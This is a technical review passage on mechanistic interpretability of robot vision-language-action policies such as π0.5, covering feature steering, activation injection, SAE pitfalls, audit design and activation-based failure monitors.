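Breaking a policy is easier than adjusting it. In the most successful adjustment, Jin and colleagues increased a feature in the action expert by half, and the robot lifted a bowl 7.2 centimeters higher while completing all 20 rollouts. In another task, a different feature raised the lift by 6.1 centimeters and the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts, but that feature came from the random group, so the event ranking had not helped find it. Both features were also the best of several tested, and selecting the best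 result tends to exaggerate an effect.

A follow-up used new SAEs and 30 new starting positions per task. Increasing one event feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 0.9 centimeters higher than with no edit and 2.2 centimeters higher than with the same change to a random feature, with 29 successes out of 30. This is level-three evidence, but the effect is small. A second feature, tested on lifting a carton of milk, did no better than a random one. Strengthening the bowl feature did not increase the lift when the robot received an unrelated instruction, so the feature could adjust a movement already under way but not start one.

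### Training only some attention heads

Researchers can also use a model's internals to decide which parts to retrain. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* selects the attention heads whose activations best group situations that call for similar movements. The researchers chose 20 of the backbone's 144 heads for each task and trained them on 20 demonstrations. They compared this with applying LoRA to all heads. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices. Each success rate below comes from 40 trials on a real Franka arm.

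| Task | π0, all heads | π0, selected heads | π0.5, all heads | π0.5, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place marker in mug | 75% | 80% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Press button hard | 45% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Pick up cube | 75% | 90% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Place cube in bowl | 60% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Push cup to bowl | 10% | 17.5% | 20% | 27.5% |

The method that selects heads did better in nine of the ten comparisons while training about 96 percent fewer parameters, although many of the gaps amount to only a few trials. It is less clear that the selected heads are responsible, because the method also trains the MLPs in their layers. When the researchers trained only the heads' queries, which determine what each head attends to, success on the marker task was 10 percent, no better than without training. Training the MLPs as well raised it to 80 percent. The paper doesn't report a test with 20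 random heads, which would separate the benefit of choosing the right heads from that of training fewer parameters on so few examples.

### Concepts or movement quantities?

Speed and height are simple quantities that a controller could measure without access to the model. "About to grasp" is more abstract, since the same feature works for a bowl, a pot and a can of soup, but it is still a stage of a movement. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* instead uses successful and failed rollouts to find the parts of activation space that matter for success. This could make a robot more reliable without identifying any concept.

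The remaining experiments by Buurmeijer and colleagues are the strongest candidates for steering through concepts. They trained probes to predict how π0.5 would grasp an object or which of two objects it would pick up, then adjusted the model's internal activations to move the probes' readings toward the preferred choice. All of these tests used a real robot except the one with the wine bottle.

| Preferred choice | No edit | Prompt | Clamped neurons | Probe correction |
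|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The effects are large, and the robot still picked up an object in every real-robot test, but the researchers did not test whether it could then complete the blender or oven task. The results also don't establish that the probe detects "banana" or "safe to put in a blender". The probe was trained on 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy, so it could have used anything that predicts the robot's choice, including which side the arm was about to move toward. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers swapped the objects' positions. If the banana was usually on the left, an activation direction representing "left" would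 have worked just as well.

Jin and colleagues did vary the positions, placing red and yellow chips in front of a real arm in balanced layouts so that position could not stand in for color. Following the method of Häon and colleagues, they steered π0.5 with six vectors whose top tokens related to red, or six whose top tokens related to yellow, and told the robot to approach the chips without naming a color. Over ten rollouts each, the results overlapped with those for six random vectors, while naming the color in the instruction had a clearer effect. Suppressing SAE features in the last layer of the action expert kept the arm farther from the chips named in the instruction, but it did not give the researchers reliable control over which color the robot approached.

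## Does a robot policy represent the task or replay a path?

In the banana test, steering toward "banana" and steering toward "left" could have had the same effect. Whenever an object stays in one place throughout training, researchers can't tell from steering single features whether a policy has learned the object or the place. They have to separate the two to find out.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's activations during one task and injected them throughout a rollout of another. They conclude that VLAs store movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. Their strongest injections can't establish this, because such injections determine the arm's movements regardless of what the policy would otherwise have done. Tests without injection suggest a mixture of representing the task and replaying a path, because π0.5 often chooses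 a familiar movement that doesn't fit the request, then adjusts it to an object's position.

### Injecting one task into another scene

This is the largest causal study of VLAs so far, with more than 420,000 rollouts on four simulated benchmarks. It covers π0.5, X-VLA, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements. It also includes ACT, which takes no language input, but the injection did not change its output, so ACT provides no evidence either way.

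In each test, the robot faced the scene of one task, the destination, while the researchers replaced some of its activations with activations recorded during another task, the source. In the main test on π0.5, they replaced the output of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers every time the model planned a movement. If the recorded activations represented an object, the arm might reach for that object in the destination scene. If they represented a place, the arm should go to where the object had been in the source scene, even if nothing was there in the destination scene.

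To measure which task the robot followed, Grant and colleagues compared its movement $a_t$ at each step with the movements from ordinary rollouts of the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t,\,a_t^{\mathrm{src}})-\cos(a_t,\,a_t^{\mathrm{dst}}),\qquad \text{override rate}=P\big(\Delta_t>0 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t|>0.05\big)$$

A positive $\Delta_t$ means that the robot moved more as it would in the source task. The override rate excludes differences of 0.05 or less, which count as ties. The rate can therefore be 100 percent even if the robot clearly followed the source task in only four of ten steps and the other six were ties.

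| Model | Episodes | Success at the destination task | Override rate | Rate with ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (by gripper velocity, 180 episodes) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Ties hardly matter for π0.5, but they make up about 60 percent of X-VLA's steps, so X-VLA's near-perfect override rate covers only the other 40 percent or so. Two tasks can both begin by reaching forward, so a tie doesn't mean that the robot carried out the destination task. The ranking of the models still depends heavily on how the researchers treat ties.

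The two lowest rates are averages of very different results. GR00T's rate was 85.6 percent on LIBERO-Goal, where tasks are short, but 33.3 percent on the longest tasks. SmolVLA's was 78.6 percent for injections into the action expert and 25.6 percent for injections into the vision-language model. Injections into the expert sent the arm to the wrong places, while injections into the vision-language model tended to make it stall. SmolVLA also received a weaker intervention than the others, because the researchers could replace only what each MLP added to the residual stream, not the whole stream.

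Disruption alone does not explain the result for π0.5. Injecting random directions of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5 percent over 200 episodes, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The random injections still cut success from 95 to 30 percent on one group of tasks and from 92 percent to zero on another.

### The same test on a real arm

The researchers also fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e arm. Without injection, it succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They then swapped activations between two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl.

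When told to move the toy but injected with the recording for the blocks, the robot followed the block task in all 26 runs. When the instruction and recording were swapped, it followed the toy task in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it also reached for the toy first, but failed to grasp it and moved on to something else. Without injection, the robot never followed the wrong task, and injecting random directions of equal size made it do so in only one of 48 runs.

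Grant and colleagues moved the source object 10 to 15 centimeters from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on empty air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm smoothly stacked them in the wrong color order. They take these results as evidence that the injected activations encode coordinates rather than objects.

### What overwriting the last layers guarantees

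An appendix to the same paper contains the main reason for doubt. As π0.5 refines random noise ε into a movement, each of its ten passes adds a correction $c_k$ computed from the output of the action expert's last layer. If a researcher replaces that output with a recording in every pass, the corrections are those of the source run, and the final movement is

$$a=\varepsilon+\sum_{k=1}^{10}c_k^{\mathrm{src}}=a^{\mathrm{src}}+(\varepsilon-\varepsilon^{\mathrm{src}})$$

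The formula no longer includes the camera images, the instruction or the earlier layers. If the new run also starts from the source run's noise, the two noise terms cancel and the robot receives exactly the recorded movement. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. On the real arm, they reused the source noise because the injection had only a weak effect without it.

The real-arm test therefore amounts to playing back a recording of motor commands. The arm would go to the old position even if the policy that produced the recording normally tracks objects perfectly. The 50 misses show that the end of the action expert contains particular movements, as we would expect of the last step before the motors, but not how the policy chose them. Without injection and with the source task's instruction, the same policy did reach for the moved object.

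The simulated runs used fresh noise, so their movements were not exact copies, but the corrections still came entirely from the recording. A high override rate is therefore unsurprising. The rate stayed at 54 of 54 episodes when the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on a tenth of the data, which they take as a sign that position-bound movements don't depend on the amount of data. This result is hard to interpret, because if the injection determines the movement, the rate would be high regardless of how the policy had learned the task.

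Blending the recorded activations with the live ones lets the current scene keep some influence. At half strength, 34 of 35 episodes followed the source task, and at quarter strength only four did. This is better evidence that the recorded activations can outweigh the current scene, but it comes from one version of the model and seven pairs of tasks.

The override rate can also be high when the robot does not replay a path in order. When the researchers shuffled the steps of the recording, π0.5's rate fell only from 100 to 87 percent, and three other fine-tuned versions still had rates of 70 to 83 percent. The measure apparently detects the general direction of movement more than a particular sequence. Comparing the shapes of whole paths is a stricter test. On LIBERO-Goal, 90.7 percent of injected paths were closer in shape to the source task's path than to the destination's. On the long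 tasks, the figure was 45.8 percent, based on only 24 episodes, and the researchers attribute this to injected runs that ended early.

*The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns that tools built for language models rely on properties a VLA may lack, such as a single pass through the network for each output. Without those properties, the tools still return plausible numbers, but the numbers may not mean what they do for a language model.

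### Choosing a familiar movement, then tracking the object

Researchers can also test for replay by changing the scene or the instruction without changing the model. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did this with versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 fine-tuned on LIBERO. People watched 381 rollouts of π0.5 under changed conditions and labeled what the robot did. In 69 percent, the robot carried out behavior from its training, which could be the original task, another demonstrated task or a mixture. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27 percent and moved incoherently in 4 percent.

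Three tests on picking up objects separate choosing a target from reaching it:

| Change to the scene (instruction unchanged) | What π0.5 did |
|---|---|
| Target moved 10 cm | Completed the task in 25 of 30 rollouts |
| Target swapped with another object | Kept to the original movement in 25 of 30 |
| Objects swapped, and the one now in the target's old place moved 10 cm | Followed that wrong object in 9 of 9 |

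The policy passed the first test, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates, but it failed the second, which it would have passed by looking for the named object. In the third, the robot chose its target by where the named object used to be, then used its cameras to follow whatever was there now. These results fit a policy that retrieves a rough movement and corrects it by sight.

Grant and colleagues report a sign of the same dependence on familiar layouts. On one long task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting arrangements in one series, but succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 attempts in the two neighboring series.

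Chen and colleagues also injected activations before the last layers. They replaced the stored information that π0.5's action expert receives from the vision-language backbone and let the expert compute the movement itself. The arm ended up nearer the injected task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 controls, but it never completed that task. The effect appeared in every rollout for 25 of the 50 task pairs and in no rollout for 21. This intervention was much less reliable than overwriting the last layers, but it doesn't dictate the movement as that method does.

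The failure to complete the injected task is not evidence against an internal goal. The stored information included the images from the start of the other task, so the expert had no current view of the scene. A policy that uses current images to correct its movements should fail to finish the task without them.

Training affects how strongly a policy ties a task to a layout. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real UR5e arm, using 400 demonstrations in each run. When all 400 used one layout, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. When they covered four layouts, it succeeded in 30 of 40, and in 35 of 40 when each training step also paired demonstrations from different layouts. In simulation, using four times as many demonstrations of the usual kind did little to help with swapped objects. If the same instruction always calls for nearly the same movement, a policy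 can do well in training by associating the two.

An average score can hide the fact that a policy is replaying a path. *RageVLA* (2026) reports that OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered objects, positions and instructions, but solves none of the tests that move objects or change the task. The total also includes tests that change appearance or wording, where the old movement still works.

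### Instructions that are readable but not always used

In most LIBERO tasks, the scene layout reveals which task the robot has to do. But the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. Grant and colleagues compared success with the correct instruction and with no instruction.

| Model | LIBERO-Object, where the layout reveals the task | LIBERO-Goal, where it does not |
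|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | – |

Four of the five models could still complete some tasks from vision alone when the layout revealed the task, though π0.5 lost about two thirds of its successes. An earlier version of the paper reported almost no loss for π0.5, from 77.4 to 77.0 percent, and concluded that it ignored its prompts. SmolVLA failed completely, but a version trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, had an 82 percent success rate on easy tasks without an instruction, compared with 85 percent with one. The difference therefore comes at least partly from training.

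These drops don't prove that the models use the meaning of an instruction, because an empty prompt is unlike anything in their fine-tuning data and might disrupt a policy for that reason. In a more specific test, π0.5 was told *not* to do a task and did it anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts.

Probes on late layers identified the type of prompt with more than 99 percent accuracy in every model that takes instructions, so this information is present even when the behavior hardly depends on it. However, telling an empty prompt from a normal one is easy. Identifying the goal was harder, and accuracy in π0.5's backbone peaked at 76.4 percent.

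Grant and colleagues then tested whether the backbone's goal information affects behavior. They replaced each instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and added a direction computed from the difference between the true instruction and the filler. When they added one such direction at an early layer of π0.5's backbone, the robot completed the chosen LIBERO-Goal task in 113 of 150 episodes. It completed the task in 12 episodes with the filler alone, 6 with random directions of equal size, and 139 with the true instruction. This is level-three evidence, and it is stronger than most steering results for VLAs.

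Similar edits worked in X-VLA, GR00T and SmolVLA, but all three needed a different vector for each token position, and in X-VLA the edit also had to cover the image tokens. The edits failed in OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 8 of 30 episodes with the edit and 6 of 30 with the filler. So not all VLAs have a single direction for a goal.

This result only partly settles whether the policy represents the task or replays a path. Each direction came from rollouts in the same scene, where every goal had its own familiar movement. A direction that restores "turn on the stove" might represent the stove as a goal, or only select the movement that usually goes with those words. A researcher could tell the two apart by moving the stove and then adding the direction.

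Whether language or vision has more influence also depends on the test. Using recorded frames from the UR5e, Chen and colleagues swapped either the instruction or the image in the input to π0.5's action expert. Swapping the instruction redirected the planned movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while swapping the image did so in about one fifth. Whether a policy needs an instruction may depend on what it sees, but when it uses one, the instruction can affect where the arm goes more than the image does.

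### How an accurate SAE can break a policy

The action expert in π0.5 has 50 tokens, one for each time step of the movement it is planning. A researcher can give an SAE each token's activation separately, or average the 50 activations first. With averaging, the SAE returns a single vector, and the researcher writes it back to all 50 positions:

$$\text{separate: } \hat h_i=\mathrm{SAE}(h_i),\qquad \text{averaged: } \hat h_i=\mathrm{SAE}\Big(\tfrac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}h_j\Big)\ \text{ for every } i$$

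The averaged version can have an R² above 0.95 because that score measures how well the SAE reconstructs the average, not the information lost by averaging. If the activations were 1, 5 and 9 at three time steps, as the robot approached, grasped and lifted an object, a perfect SAE would reconstruct the average of 5 and write it back at all three steps, erasing the differences between them.

Grant and colleagues ran the policies with each kind of reconstruction in place of the original activations. The table shows average success over all the layers they tested.

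| Model | Original activations | SAE on separate tokens | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action part | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT evidently depend on the differences between tokens. The researchers infer that the action tokens in the other three models have nearly the same activations at every position. This is less certain for SmolVLA, because its hooks again replaced only the MLPs' contributions, so the rest of the residual stream could preserve the differences. Averaging also harms X-VLA and GR00T at some layers. In separate single-layer tests, it cut success to 3.3 percent in X-VLA and 2.0 percent in GR00T.

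Success also depends on how the researcher writes the SAE's output back into the model. In those single-layer tests, adding only the SAE's edit to the original activations, instead of replacing them, restored success to 100 percent in X-VLA and 82 percent in GR00T, and raised it from zero to 73.3 percent in OpenVLA-OFT. Averaging over tokens is therefore less harmful when a researcher only wants to adjust a feature. Swann and colleagues, for example, trained their SAEs on averaged tokens but steered by adding directions. Such SAEs still can't reveal features that distinguish one planned time step from another.

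Separate tokens did not guarantee success either. In the original OpenVLA, SAEs with an R² of 0.87 to 0.96 reduced task success to zero at every layer but the last. Jin and colleagues also saw accurate SAEs fail in this model. Grant and colleagues suggest that a small error can make the model choose a different movement token, and that the mistake then compounds over later tokens.

Whether averaging the tokens helps also depends on which information the SAE has to preserve. In X-VLA, averaging worked better for preserving movement but not for preserving a goal. At the first layer, edits that replaced a missing instruction worked in 50 of 90 episodes without an SAE, in 54 with an SAE on separate tokens and in only 2 with an SAE on the average. Averaging the edit over positions without an SAE reduced success to 14 of 90, so averaging itself removed most of the goal information.

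## What could an audit of a robot's internals establish?

An audit tests a stated claim about a system. The claim should name the exact model, the behavior and the conditions, and the auditor should decide beforehand which results would refute it. For example, "When told to pick up the red mug, this arm reaches for it wherever it stands on the table" is specific enough to test, while "This arm understands objects" is too vague.

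Internal evidence can help when the same behavior has several possible explanations, but it can also mislead. Barez and colleagues list false confidence, caused by partial or incorrect understanding, as one risk of using mechanistic interpretability for safety.

### Does the arm choose an object or a place?

Suppose a company has fine-tuned π0.5 to fetch mugs and makes the claim about the red mug. A blue mug is also on the table.

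The auditor should start with behavior, because a simple test, such as swapping the mugs, may settle the matter. The version of π0.5 that Chen and colleagues tested usually kept to its original movement after such a swap, which would refute the claim. New instructions can expose the same weakness. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) combined the actions and objects of a simulated kitchen into 87 instructions outside the benchmark, 24 of which a language model labeled as feasible. None of four VLAs, including π0.5, completed any of the 24. In 43 of the 87 runs, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead.

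If the arm passes these tests, the auditor can ask whether it succeeds because it recognizes the mug. If so, the auditor would have some reason to expect it to succeed in untested layouts.

The auditor then looks for layers where an edit can affect the choice. In π0.5, an edit after the backbone's last layer can't reach the arm. An auditor who edits there, as is natural in a language model because the last layer feeds the output head, might wrongly conclude that the mug's identity doesn't matter. Overwriting the end of the action expert causes the opposite error, because it replays a recorded movement regardless of how the policy normally chooses its target. Adding random vectors at different depths, as Swann and colleagues did, shows which layers can influence the arm at all.

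The auditor then has to validate the reading tool on this model, using camera images in which the position of each mug is known. Without this check, someone using the logit lens could mistake the background for the mug, since some image encoders give inverted maps. Attention needs checking too. Darwish and colleagues measured how much of OpenVLA's attention fell on the named object early in a run, giving more weight to attention that influenced the movement. The median share was 26 percent when the arm went on to engage with the object and 6 percent when it did not. But the objects never moved in these simulations, so the measurement could not distinguish attention to an object from attention to its usual place. The validation images for the mug claim should therefore show the red mug on the left in half of the images and on the right in the other half.

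To test whether the policy uses this information, the auditor changes "red mug" to "blue mug" in the activations and checks whether the arm switches mugs. The auditor could compute this edit the same way as a refusal steering vector. But if the red mug was usually on the left in the recordings, the edit would also contain "left", so the red mug should appear equally often on each side. The auditor also needs to test the edit with the red mug on each side, because vectors for "red mug" and "left" send the arm to the same place when the red mug is on the left and to different places when it is on the right. If one vector has no effect, the policy may still use the information, because the edit may need more dimensions, as it did when researchers steered V-JEPA 2 with probe weights.

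A single reply often shows whether steering a chat model worked. An edit to a robot policy, however, can change the next planned movement while the arm still ends up at the same mug, so the auditor has to run complete rollouts and record which mug the arm grasps and whether it finishes the task. In some rollouts, the mug should be somewhere it never stood in training. If the arm still goes to the mug's old spot, it is probably following a path learned in training, unless the intervention itself dictates the movement.

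Each intervention also needs to be compared with a random one of the same size. Random injections can make π0.5 fail too, so a change in behavior is weak evidence by itself. Jin and colleagues' experiment with colored chips comes closest to this audit. In that experiment, color vectors did not clearly outperform random ones.

Finally, the auditor should report the failures that the monitor missed, including runs in which the internal reading was right but the arm failed. In most of the failures that Darwish and colleagues' attention monitor missed, the policy attended to the right object but failed to grasp it. The number of runs matters too. If the arm picks the right mug in all of 30 independent runs, its true error rate could still be almost 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without an error, which takes much longer with a real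 arm than with a chat model.

### Predicting failure from activations

A developer could also make the more modest claim that a monitor will raise an alarm before the robot fails, which doesn't require explaining how the policy works. Researchers had already trained classifiers on language models' internal activations to detect false answers, and *SAFE* (2025) applied the same idea to VLAs.

SAFE trains a small network to produce a failure score at every step from the policy's last-layer activations, using rollouts labeled only as successes or failures. The usual measure of such monitors is ROC-AUC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, with 50 percent expected by chance. On tasks outside the training data, the better of SAFE's two versions averaged 78.0 percent across four simulated settings. The best alternative, which also used activations, averaged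 73.9 percent. Monitors that used only the policy's output did best in two of the four settings, although they had to sample ten possible actions at each step.

A monitor can also do without examples of failure. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, trained a linear probe on π0.5's activations during successful demonstrations. The probe predicts how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If $\hat\zeta_t$ is its prediction at step t and μ is the average length of a successful run, the failure score is

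$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\left(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

A high score means the robot is behind schedule. The table compares this probe with other monitors of the same policy in simulation, using ROC-AUC on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Monitor | Input | All tasks in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND-OE | Camera images | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| logpZO | Activations | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| SAFE (MLP version) | Activations | 0.930 | 0.896 |
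| Progress probe | Activations | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| ACE | Planned movements | 0.793 | 0.843 |

A monitor that uses activations can still fail on new tasks. The logpZO monitor flags activations unlike those in successful runs, and it did as badly on new tasks as the monitor that flags unusual images. Part of the progress signal also seems to predate robot training. In a separate comparison, a probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind π0.5, scored 0.88, compared with 0.93 for a probe on π0.5 itself.

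Many alarms come late. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the progress probe caught 19 percent of failures by halfway through the episode and 64 percent by the end. SAFE's other version, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, caught 37 and 72 percent at the same points.

Results on a real robot arm varied widely by task. When Bhardwaj and colleagues scored each moment separately, the probe's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26, worse than guessing, for pouring coffee beans. They suggest that spilled beans may hardly change the activations. But probes trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the beans task, and there were only 20 rollouts per task, so the figures are probably unstable.

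*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured timing more strictly. The researchers had Google's Gemini mark when each failure began and counted an alarm only if it came by then. They trained their own probe, VLA-TuG, only on activations from before the failure. Their score is the percentage of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40 percent. A monitor that flagged failing and successful runs equally often would score 20. On new tasks, VLA-TuG scored between 39.0 and 47.9 in simulation but only 25.8 on a real robot.

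### Activations or movements?

It is unclear whether activations give better warnings than the movements themselves. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that measures how large the planned movements are and how much each new plan disagrees with the previous one. Using only the first quarter of each rollout, the monitor had a ROC-AUC of 71 to 76 percent on new tasks, compared with 59 to 71 percent for SAFE's MLP version. The researchers argue that probes overfit to familiar tasks because activations mix the robot's behavior with the appearance of the scene.

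Podolinsky and colleagues found the reverse, with ActProbe doing worse than both versions of SAFE on new tasks in all five simulated settings. The two studies used different measures and mostly different benchmarks, and each team's own monitor did best in most of that team's comparisons on new tasks. An independent test of the monitors on the same rollouts would be more convincing.

Darwish and colleagues compared several signals under one stopping rule, using failures caused by rewording the instructions. Across four policies, their attention monitor caught 87 to 100 percent of failures, compared with 72 to 100 percent for the same method applied to movements and 73 to 100 percent for a probe trained on labeled failures. All of them wrongly stopped about 3 to 5 percent of successful runs. The results for π0.5, however, are based on only 11 failures.

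The signals may be most useful together. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) combined a measure of unusual activations with a measure of disagreement between successive plans. Plan disagreement detected jerky movements well, while unusual activations worked better when a robot kept repeating a failed action. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus, plan disagreement alone was more accurate than unusual activations or the combination. But for one of the two policies, X-VLA, the combination gave the best balance of accuracy and early warning.

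Seligmann and colleagues note that both measures can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction. This is the failure at issue in the mug audit, since an arm that reaches smoothly for the wrong mug in a familiar scene may look normal on both measures.

### How far to trust an alarm

Developers usually set a monitor's threshold using successful runs. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they choose a threshold that about 5 percent of those runs would cross. That rate is guaranteed only if later runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a probe modeled on SAFE and set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate had an actual rate of 26.5 percent on held-out data.

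Clutter, new objects and reworded instructions can make a threshold unreliable. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added altered scenes and instructions to the data used for training and for setting the threshold. For π0 on a real arm, this raised SAFE's F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54. A monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, though it would be useless in practice.

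Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both missed failures and false alarms. Their method gives no threshold if the data can't support both limits, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the limits. When it did give a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 percent of cases, compared with at most 21 percent for two standard methods.

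Having both limits also makes it possible to calculate how often an alarm will be right. If a share π of runs fail, the monitor catches at least a share β of them in time, and it flags at most a share α of successful runs, then

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})\ \ge\ \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Suppose β is 0.6 and α is 0.15. If half of all runs fail, at least 80 percent of alarms are correct. If only one run in ten fails, the guaranteed share falls to 31 percent, so the same monitor's alarms are less trustworthy on a robot that fails less often.

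Even a correct alarm may not be worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of a simulation at many points and replayed it from those points 128,340 times in total. Only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failed runs had a point from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded. Adding a short scripted recovery, such as releasing the object and backing away, raised the number to 34.

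The researchers also calculated whether stopping and resetting the robot saves time. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7 percent of runs, always by running out of time. Immediately stopping a run that would fail saved about 0.23 resets' worth of time, while stopping one that would succeed wasted 1.1 to 1.3 resets' worth. Even a monitor that caught every failure immediately would therefore save time only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3 percent. On the two strong policies, none of the real monitors was shown to save time compared with never intervening. The probe modeled on SAFE saved time in three of six tests on deliberately weakened policies, which failed more often. These figures assume that failure only wastes time. If a failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

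The same study found a flaw in how researchers often evaluate monitors. Every failure lasted until the 220-step limit, so counting steps separated failures from successes perfectly. The progress probe's formula has the same weakness, because the score would rise with t even if $\hat\zeta_t$ never changed, and long runs would set off the alarm. The score from SAFE's MLP version also rises with time, since it increases by a positive amount at every step. Comparing only an early part of each episode reduces the problem. In the tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, this lowered the ROC-AUC of a simple monitor that detects stalled movement from 0.979 to 0.637.

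Elapsed time can't fully explain the progress probe's results, because a probe using the same formula on another model's activations scored only 0.61. Still, an audit of any failure monitor should compare it with a baseline that uses only elapsed time.

### Do vision and robot models need separate research?

Some researchers doubt that vision and robot models need their own interpretability program. They argue that the main obstacle is showing that mechanistic interpretability is useful at all, and they see no reason why a method that solved a problem in language models would fail in image models. They think it makes sense to check other kinds of model occasionally, but that expanding into them is not urgent. Supporters of such a program reply that image models can do impressive things at a much smaller size, which makes them easier to study. They also expect that working with visual concepts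 that have no names will teach researchers to recognize unfamiliar concepts in language models.

Some methods fail when researchers move them from language models to other models. Patch decoding gives inverted maps in CLIP, and averaging activations before applying an SAE can stop a robot policy from working. An auditor would not have expected either problem from language model results, so at least the validation has to be done separately for other kinds of models.

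The doubt about usefulness is harder to answer. Failure monitoring is among the most practical uses of a robot policy's activations, but monitors that read activations don't consistently beat those that use only the robot's movements. Most activation monitors are also simple probes, which can predict a failure without explaining it. Steering offers a few better examples, such as the probe correction by Buurmeijer and colleagues, which gave better control than a prompt over how π0.5 grasped a mug.

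Robots are a good place to test whether internal evidence is useful, because success at a task is easy to observe. One audit team could use internal evidence to predict the layouts in which an arm will choose the wrong mug, while a second team spends the same time on behavioral tests alone. If the first team finds more of the failures, the internal evidence was useful for that robot.
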